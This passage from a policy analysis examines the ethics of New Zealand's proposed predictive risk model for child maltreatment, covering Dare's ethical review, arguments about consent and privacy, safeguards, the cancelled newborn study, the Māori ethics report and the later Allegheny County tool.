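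Oakley also discussed a parent who learns from an unexpected offer of help that a new partner's characteristics have put the child at risk. He compared the partner's information to genetic results that matter to a whole family. Some ethicists treat such results like a joint bank account, and on that view the parent's right to know could override the partner's claim to confidentiality. The problem could arise fairly often, since a new partner's arrival triggered a new score.

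Downie wanted more attention to another aspect of privacy, people's control over how others use their information. MSD could keep every record secret and still use them for a purpose the people concerned never agreed to. This concern fits the model better than the bedroom window example does, and it makes consent a central question.

### The argument about consent

Dare begins with benefit application forms, which include a notice that the information is for the "care and protection needs of children" and for providing support and services to the family. Using it to prevent maltreatment is therefore arguably consistent with what applicants agreed to. One objection is that people who need money for their children are in no position to bargain over the terms. Dare replies that disregarding their choice for that reason would be paternalistic, because people often have to choose between options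 they dislike.

Downie found this reading of the forms "a stretch". She doubted that applicants understand MSD could use their information to classify them as high risk for child maltreatment. Without that understanding, their consent would not be informed.

Dare thinks she is probably right about what applicants understand, but considers her question incomplete. Applicants would also need to know how the tool works and what a high score might lead to. He suggests they might consent if they understood that few people would see the score and that any help would be optional and supportive.

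This reply replaces what applicants have agreed to with what they might agree to if they knew more. If MSD expects people to consent, it can give them the fuller explanation and ask. But some parents would then refuse, perhaps including some whose children were at the highest risk.

Dare concedes that MSD cannot safely rely on the forms as evidence of informed consent, and observes that their wording might allow wider uses of the information than he thinks appropriate. He instead rests the case on children's competing interests. The Privacy Act let the Privacy Commissioner authorise uses that would otherwise breach its principles, if the public interest outweighed the interference with privacy "to a substantial degree". Professional codes for doctors and social workers also allow disclosure in some cases where withholding information would endanger someone.

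Archard thought the comparison with emergencies "a little forced", because the expected gain was in children's health. Dare answers that a credible risk to an identifiable child might be enough.

Without consent, the defence of the model depends heavily on how much good it does. If the help prevented nearly half of the expected findings of maltreatment, as the 2012 report assumed, there would be a strong public interest in using the records. If it prevented only a tenth, it would be much harder to show that the benefit substantially outweighed the interference.

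Recommendation 2, to add more databases, makes the consent problem worse. Parents have to register a birth by law, so Dare accepts that registration is hardly evidence that they agree voluntarily to other uses of the data. Downie thought an appeal to consent might be "an even greater stretch" for records like these. According to MSD's feasibility study, linking benefit and child protection records would comply with the Privacy Act because the purposes are directly related, but linking different agencies' records could require separate authorisation.

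The same study reports that adding birth records would somewhat reduce the over-representation of families on benefits but would not substantively improve accuracy. Widening the databases would therefore spread the burden of scoring more evenly, but would require using more people's information without their consent. Dare discusses both effects but does not weigh them against each other.

### What the safeguards control

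| What they control | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Who sees the scores, and how staff use private information | 6: give the model's output only to senior, trained staff<br>7: consider how much detail they need<br>14: monitor and minimise invasions of privacy that could appear discriminatory<br>15: place these staff under a specific duty of confidentiality |
| What families experience | 5: intervene at the minimum level necessary<br>8: train staff to see that flagged families have done no wrong, and to support rather than punish them<br>9: treat them much like other families<br>10: work with the media to reduce stigma<br>11: keep the help voluntary |
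| Who decides | 16: do not replace experienced professionals' judgement<br>17: name the staff or services responsible for monitoring the model and engaging with families |

In discussing Recommendation 7, Dare says staff could receive a family's full details, a list of names and scores, or only the names of the families at highest risk. He would prefer names alone if staff could still offer effective help, and he expects agencies that want more information to show why it is essential.

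Several other recommendations are weaker than they look. Recommendations 5, 6 and 14 apply only so far as they are consistent with achieving the model's benefits, and Recommendation 10 is only to explore ways of working with the media. An agency could circulate scores widely and still claim to comply if it judged this necessary. Downie thought Recommendation 14 too narrow and wanted MSD to monitor, minimise and justify all invasions of privacy, not just those that could appear discriminatory. The final version kept the narrower wording.

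Recommendation 8 is also inaccurate for some families, because a flagged parent might already have maltreated another child. It would be more accurate to tell staff that the score itself does not show that anyone has done anything wrong.

Downie wanted Recommendation 17 to include her proposal for continuing ethical oversight, because she expected agencies to need help turning general principles into policy and practice. The final recommendation omits it. She also wanted MSD to commit explicitly to the review's conditions. Her five-year check would come late, since families could experience stigma or pressure from the first visit.

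### Confirmation bias and professional judgement

Dare argues that risk scores could either worsen or reduce confirmation bias. A social worker who knows from the start that a family is in the top decile may notice mainly the evidence that fits that score. But staff could also use the score to test their own assumptions about what sort of people harm children. He adds that staff might wrongly credit their own intervention whenever a flagged child turns out to be safe.

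Giving staff only a list of names, as Dare prefers, would make the second prediction less likely to come true. Staff would still know that every family on the list was high-risk, but they would have no scores to compare with their own judgements.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied how staff use such scores in Douglas County, Colorado. The county's tool, developed with help from a centre at the Auckland University of Technology, scores children from 1 to 20 for their risk of removal from home within two years. The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment and decided which to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see the scores, and those teams looked at them only after an initial discussion.

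Staff welcomed scores that matched their view, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question one. Staff found middling scores unhelpful. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away by saying the tool gave too much weight to family history or particular risk factors, or lacked context. In one case they decided not to investigate despite a score of 19. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and in both a high score prompted staff to look further into a report.

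This is some evidence against Dare's hope that scores would correct bias, because staff accepted a score without question when it matched their own judgment and looked for faults in it only when they disagreed. It doesn't show that they were wrong to do so, because the tool did not use the contents of the current report, which sometimes described a recent injury or crisis, and the researchers did not test which decisions were better for the children. The study also covers only one county, soon after it introduced the tool.

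The study does not test Dare's more pessimistic prediction either, because the Colorado teams formed a view before they saw the score. Under the New Zealand proposal, the model would flag children about whom nobody had raised a concern, so a high score could be the first thing staff learned about a family. A score seen that early has more opportunity to shape what staff notice.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in the United States. Supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual records increased services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

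Dare relies mainly on the judgement of experienced staff to prevent misuse. He hopes that automation will free them from entering data so that they can concentrate on how to respond. Archard observed that the value of this discretion depends on how much confidence staff have in the model. In Colorado, staff often trusted a score too little to let it change their minds. In its feasibility study, MSD warns that staff may instead rely on a tool and give too little weight to what they can see for themselves. It recommends training on when to override a score.

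Recommendation 17 leaves open who should approach the family. A nurse who already visits may be the natural choice, but Dare recognises that approaching the family in this way could conflict with the nurse's existing role. The Northampton results make the choice more important. Baron and colleagues found that scores led to more foster placements as well as more services, whereas Dare, in his case for the model, assumes that a high score leads only to an offer of help.

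## How the review was used and disputed

Dare took a public position on the model 11 months before he completed his review. Several critics had attacked the plan in the press soon after the White Paper appeared. Dare replied in the NZ Herald on 25 October 2012, according to *Not on My Watch!*, Ballantyne's 2021 thesis about the episode.

Dare gave most space to Patrick Kelly, a doctor who headed the country's main child abuse unit. Kelly had pointed out that services already chose families for extra help from a short list of known risk factors, and asked why the Government didn't just use that list. He also thought agencies could share information by letting their staff talk to one another. Dare replied that staff cannot discuss thousands of families, and that such conversations usually happen after an incident rather than before one. His main answer was that the model seemed likely to predict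 better than the short list. It may well do so, but the model's AUC of 76% doesn't establish this without an AUC for the short list to compare it with.

Dare treated most of the other objections, including stigma and misplaced trust in computers, as reasons to think carefully about how to use the scores, not to reject the model. This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted to abandon the research, but it is less useful to a minister deciding whether to go ahead, because the benefits and burdens depend on how the scores are used. David Fergusson, a researcher at the University of Otago, had asked for pilot studies and randomised trials before any wide use, and Dare gives no reason in his article to skip them.

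### The referees' verdicts and MSD's conclusion

Archard commended the review strongly and "without any significant reservations". He thought its favourable conclusion was warranted "on the grounds the ethical review limits itself to considering", namely that the proposal had no significant moral drawbacks. His endorsement was limited, because he took the model's accuracy and the value of early help as given. It was also more favourable than Dare's own view that the concerns were significant but manageable.

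The other two referees were also broadly favourable. Oakley argued that the burdens on wrongly flagged parents were worth accepting, while Downie considered the scheme acceptable only if MSD followed the recommendations. Archard and Oakley were judging a draft, since they reported in June 2013, according to the Social Investment Agency's list of the project's papers, *Predictive Modelling*.

The Ministry of Social Development then took its official conclusion from the review. It wrote on its web page that careful implementation could greatly reduce some of the ethical concerns, and that the model's potential benefits plausibly outweighed the rest. This wording repeats Dare's closing sentence almost exactly, but the Ministry left out his explicit condition for approving the model, that the 17 recommendations be addressed.

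MSD also applied the review's conclusion to a different use of the model. It wrote that it would "as a result" test whether scores could improve decisions about children already reported to Child, Youth and Family, whereas Dare had assessed a plan to find children before anyone reported them. The new use was more cautious, and MSD promised to begin with simulations on old cases, but the review's weighing of benefits and burdens does not automatically apply to it.

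Few outsiders could have noticed the omission for a long time. Ballantyne reproduces part of a June 2015 radio programme in which the journalist Teresa Cowie said MSD had put the documents online only after she asked for them that May, some 20 months after Dare finished. Dorothy Adams, the MSD manager she interviewed, admitted the ministry had been slow to release them. MSD said it had presented the papers to professional forums and its Māori Reference Group over the previous two years.

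### The newborn model and the cancelled study

Meanwhile, MSD's researchers had built a version of the model that could score nearly every child at birth. It used benefit, child protection, birth, health and sentencing records. Among the 5% of children born in 2007 with the highest scores, 31% had a finding by age five and 57% had at least one notification, according to *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling to Identify New-Born Children* (Blank, Cram and colleagues, 2013).

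With about 60,000 births a year, the top 5% would be about 3,000 children, close to the 3,284 in deciles 9 and 10 of the original model. The false positive share is 69%, compared with 63% in those deciles. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different children and the original model could be run later, when a benefit spell began after birth. Still, it suggests that wider coverage did not make a flag more reliable.

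In November 2014, MSD proposed to score all children born in 2015 and compare the scores with recorded maltreatment over the next two years. *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, a 2015 newspaper report by McLean, describes the plan from official documents. Researchers would have updated the linked records every week or fortnight. They would also have asked district health boards with good systems for spotting families in need to list the infants they would consider for intensive help. After two years, the researchers would have checked whether the model improved on those lists.

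This last part would have filled a serious gap, because Dare's case for the model relies on comparing it with existing practice, and the 2012 team had not made that comparison.

Two years was a short follow-up period, however. In the 2012 data, the median time between a child reaching the top two deciles of risk and a first finding of maltreatment was about two and a half years. If the gap was similar for the newborn model, more than half of the relevant findings would have come after the study ended.

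Anne Tolley, who had just become Minister for Social Development, stopped the study within weeks. "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", she wrote on the briefing paper. The public learned of this only in July 2015, when she released the paper with her notes on it. She believed officials meant to withhold services from high-risk children to see whether the predictions came true. Russell Wills, the Children's Commissioner, understood the plan similarly.

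Bukowitz and O'Loughlin report that MSD had no such intention. MSD stated that agencies would have acted on notifications as usual, and Dare correctly wrote in August 2015 that the children would have received "exactly the same services" as without a study. He accused Tolley of inflammatory rhetoric and concluded that politics had prevailed over science.

Some of Tolley's other objections don't depend on her misreading. In a 2021 interview, she recalled that she had seen no adequate way to turn the study into a working service, and had thought officials and academics designed the model without understanding what happens in practice. She asked what an official should say at the door of a family with a high score. Dare had left much the same question open when he recommended that MSD name the staff who would engage with families.

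Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, had already advised stopping the work. MSD had commissioned him and Aron Shlonsky, a professor at the University of Melbourne, to give the ethics committee differing views. Pierse saw little value in predicting abuse slightly better when its causes centred on poverty, and called the research largely an "excuse for inaction". He also argued that even narrow programmes to prevent abuse benefit children's health and education, so restricting them to high-risk families made little sense.

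His stronger objection was that some families have the means to hide abuse or contest a finding, so a model trained on records of findings would direct attention to the kinds of family the agency already watches. The proposed study could not have detected this problem, because it would have checked the scores against the same kind of record.

Shlonsky found the study "very compelling" and thought the model's scores could reduce individual bias. But he warned that the effort would be in vain without effective services, and that successful targeting might lead a government to cut universal services.

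MSD replaced the study with a much smaller test. It planned to give social workers about 20 old, anonymised cases. One group would see the model's score and be trained to use it, while the other would see only the case information. MSD would then compare both groups' decisions with the consensus of an expert panel. This could measure whether scores move staff closer to expert opinion, but not whether the experts were right or whether any child would be safer.

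MSD also told Tolley that any live version would work on an "ask and answer" basis. Staff would combine a child's records only after someone had reported a concern and an intake worker had asked for them, so there would be no standing list of high-risk children. This would have removed much of the privacy problem, but it would also have meant abandoning the original aim of reaching families before anyone raised a concern.

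Official interest continued for a while. Werewolf's *Is big data really able to predict child abuse?* (2015) notes that the Government had asked those reviewing Child, Youth and Family to explore predictive risk modelling. But Bukowitz and O'Loughlin conclude that the political reaction ended the model's prospects in New Zealand, and that teams of officials from several ministries replaced it.

### Scoring without offering help

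Vaithianathan, the model's lead developer, objected to MSD's caution. VINE's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015) lists her radio interview of 12 May 2015. In the summary by RNZ, the national broadcaster, she says that MSD has decided against using the tool as intended, "and says it is unethical". The wording is ambiguous, but "it" almost certainly refers to MSD's decision. In the same programme, she said she was frustrated because everyone knew that working with families earlier did more good. She is unlikely to have meant the cancelled study, which did not become public until July.

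She complained that MSD could offer early help but was choosing not to. The same complaint could apply to the study, in which MSD would have scored newborns without offering them any extra help.

Part of Dare's reasoning supports such a study. He held that screening must do enough good to outweigh its burdens. Those burdens would have been fairly light if no family or social worker saw a score. MSD would still have used people's records without consent and risked a leak, but it would have learned whether the model was worth using for later children.

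Dare's reasoning about the duty to help is less favourable to MSD. He excused agencies from helping only when they could not, and MSD could have helped some of the 3,000 highest-scoring newborns. McLean reports that MSD's own application listed identifying high-risk children without a routine response as an ethical issue.

The feasibility study had already found that nearly a third of the highest-scoring children later had a finding of maltreatment. The more convincing this evidence was, the harder it became for the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) to justify observing these children's families without intervening. MSD could not easily have argued that it did not yet know whether the scores predicted maltreatment, and so had no more reason to visit the families than before.

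### Keddell's objections

In *The ethics of predictive risk modelling in the Aotearoa/New Zealand child welfare context* (2015), the social work researcher Emily Keddell argued that the model would use people's information without their consent and stigmatise them, with no clear evidence that the benefits would outweigh these harms. She also feared that it would encourage governments to treat maltreatment as a fault of individual families and neglect its social causes.

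Dare and Keddell agree about most of the burdens but disagree about how much evidence of benefit a government needs before imposing them. Dare accepts a plausible expectation of benefit, while Keddell wants the benefit demonstrated. Her standard seems better for a scheme that scores people without asking them, especially as the main estimate of benefit came from one small American trial. It would still allow a careful trial of the model, because getting the evidence requires one.

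Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, examined the decisions that produce the findings of maltreatment on which the model is trained. If social workers are more willing to record a finding against a poor family than a wealthy one in similar circumstances, a poor family's higher score will partly reflect that difference in treatment. According to Ballantyne, MSD's feasibility researchers also recognised that contact with the child protection system is a problematic stand-in for abuse.

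### The report on ethical issues for Māori

Dare had advised MSD that assessing the model's implications for Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people, needed other expertise. MSD commissioned a second report, which Dare co-wrote with Vaithianathan, de Haan and three others. About 61% of children with a maltreatment finding by age five were Māori, so the model's benefits and burdens would both fall heavily on Māori families.

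The group used Te Ara Tika, a Māori framework for research ethics that covers relationships, research design, cultural responsibility and justice. It sets out minimum standards, good practice and best practice. Blank and colleagues judged that best practice was unattainable from the start, because it requires Māori governance and a government department would run the model.

They identified a danger that Dare's review had not developed, which they called hyper-vigilance. A flagged family sees more professionals, who have more opportunities to notice maltreatment. This protects a child who is being harmed, but it can also lead to false accusations and wrongful removals. If closer watching produces more findings among flagged children, it will also make the model appear more accurate than it is.

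Stigma would also reach further than Dare described. Many Māori families would see contact from an agency as part of a long history of officials removing their children. A publicised abuse case can bring shame on an extended family or a whole iwi (tribe).

The group's most practical concern was capacity. It expected about 2,000 Māori newborns a year to count as high-risk, enough to occupy every Māori worker available for preventive services and leave none for other Māori families. It wanted an analysis of gaps in services and staffing because, without a plan to fill those gaps, identifying families would impose the model's burdens without its benefits.

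Dare's review concluded in September 2013 that the model's benefits plausibly outweighed the burdens that safeguards could not remove. He and his co-authors were more guarded in the report dated that December and updated in 2015, where they wrote that there was "no way of knowing whether any benefits would outweigh the costs". The two statements are just about compatible, because something can be plausible without being known, but MSD published the more confident one as its conclusion.

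Cindy Blackstock, a First Nations scholar and children's advocate in Canada, reviewed a draft in *An Analysis of the Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling* (2013). She agreed that MSD needed to consult Māori further and saw value in an accurate tool. But she questioned what the model added to simply helping families in deep poverty, and noted that it seemed to take no account of protective factors such as a strong cultural identity. She also wanted MSD to develop the services alongside the model rather than later.

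The final report responds to her point about poverty by arguing that only one of the main predictors, time spent on a benefit, measures poverty directly, so poverty alone might not distinguish well between families. This reply is reasonable but includes no figures. The report also adopts her warning that child welfare agencies often treat poor housing and other structural problems as failings of the parents.

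Blackstock invoked the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and its principle of "free, prior and informed consent", which implies that Māori could refuse. Blank and colleagues went less far, mainly recommending consultation. They wrote that Māori need to determine whether the risks outweigh the benefits, but did not say what MSD should do if Māori decide the risks are greater.

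### Dare's place on the model team

Dare's byline in the Herald described him as an author of the 2012 modelling report, so his connection with the project was public. It could still have affected the review. As a member of the team, he had reasons to want the project to succeed, and he had argued publicly against its critics before he assessed it. The outside referees could test his reasoning, but they were responding to questions he had chosen. An outsider might have questioned the figures more closely or kept the 2012 team's proposal to let families appeal against a score.

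The issue seems to have come up little in the debate. Archard and Blackstock did not raise it, even though Blackstock listed the 2012 modelling report under Dare's name alone. McLean's account of Pierse's objections does not mention it either. Ballantyne identifies Dare as the ethicist on the original team.

### The argument in Allegheny County

Dare later reviewed, with Gambrill, a tool that a team led by Vaithianathan developed for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county began using it in August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, the tool scores every child named in the call, and the highest score helps staff decide whether to investigate. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), Dare and Gambrill judged the tool ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations.

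Much of Dare and Gambrill's argument comes from the 2013 review, including the comparison with existing practice and the training against confirmation bias. The main change is that the tool is used after a call about a family, which they argue gives the county some reason to look into that family. Waiting for a call also limits the number of people whose records the tool uses, and staff may already have been entitled to consult those records by hand.

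They add that when an agency scores every child at birth, there is no independent reason to override the usual assumptions about consent. This is a significant concession, because Dare had argued in New Zealand that children's interests could justify using the records without consent, although nobody had reported anything about most of the families.

The consequences of a score also changed for the worse. In New Zealand, families could refuse the help, and Dare relied on this to keep the burden of a false positive low. In Allegheny County, a high score can lead to an investigation that the family did not ask for. Dare and Gambrill suggest that mandatory home visits would let experienced staff correct a mistaken score. The visits may do so, but they also burden the family.

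Dare and Gambrill also discuss race, which the 2013 review covered less. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. Dare and Gambrill compare this with police searches in the United States. If officers stop young black men more often because of prejudice, a model trained on those stops will recommend stopping them more often. They think the county's tool differs because it leads to further inquiry and help instead of punishment.

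Dare and Gambrill's argument is only partly convincing. An investigation can end with a child's removal, which many parents would consider worse than most punishments. In the Northampton County trial, scores led to more foster placements. Some evidence from Allegheny County supports Dare and Gambrill better. Racial disparities in decisions about calls shrank there when staff had to visit the family before deciding.

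They asked the county to monitor the tool continuously and not to use it as an opportunity to cut resources. The request for monitoring resembles the continuing oversight Downie had wanted in New Zealand.

Other American counties have since adopted similar tools. According to the think tank FREOPP, the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief in March 2026 on the opportunities for predictive risk modelling in child welfare.

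### New Zealand in 2026

New Zealanders are again discussing the use of predictive modelling in child protection. *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?*, published by The Conversation in March 2026, considers the opportunities and dangers of using such tools more actively while social workers are under exceptional strain.

Recent figures suggest that finding children at risk is only part of the problem. LiveNews.co.nz's *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety* (2026) carries a statement from the Independent Children's Monitor, which oversees the system. Māori make up 27% of young people but 57% of those with reports of concern and 68% of those in care. A quarter of Māori children with a report in the past year had at least 10 earlier ones. The agency handling these reports also responded more slowly to the most urgent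 ones when they concerned Māori children.

Officials had heard about these children many times, so staff would have learned little from a prediction that they were at risk. A score might still help staff decide which reports to deal with first. But the families would then need help, and *Care and protection in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), a briefing from NZCCSS, which represents social service providers, reports that funding for community services to prevent harm has fallen in recent years while reports of concern have risen.
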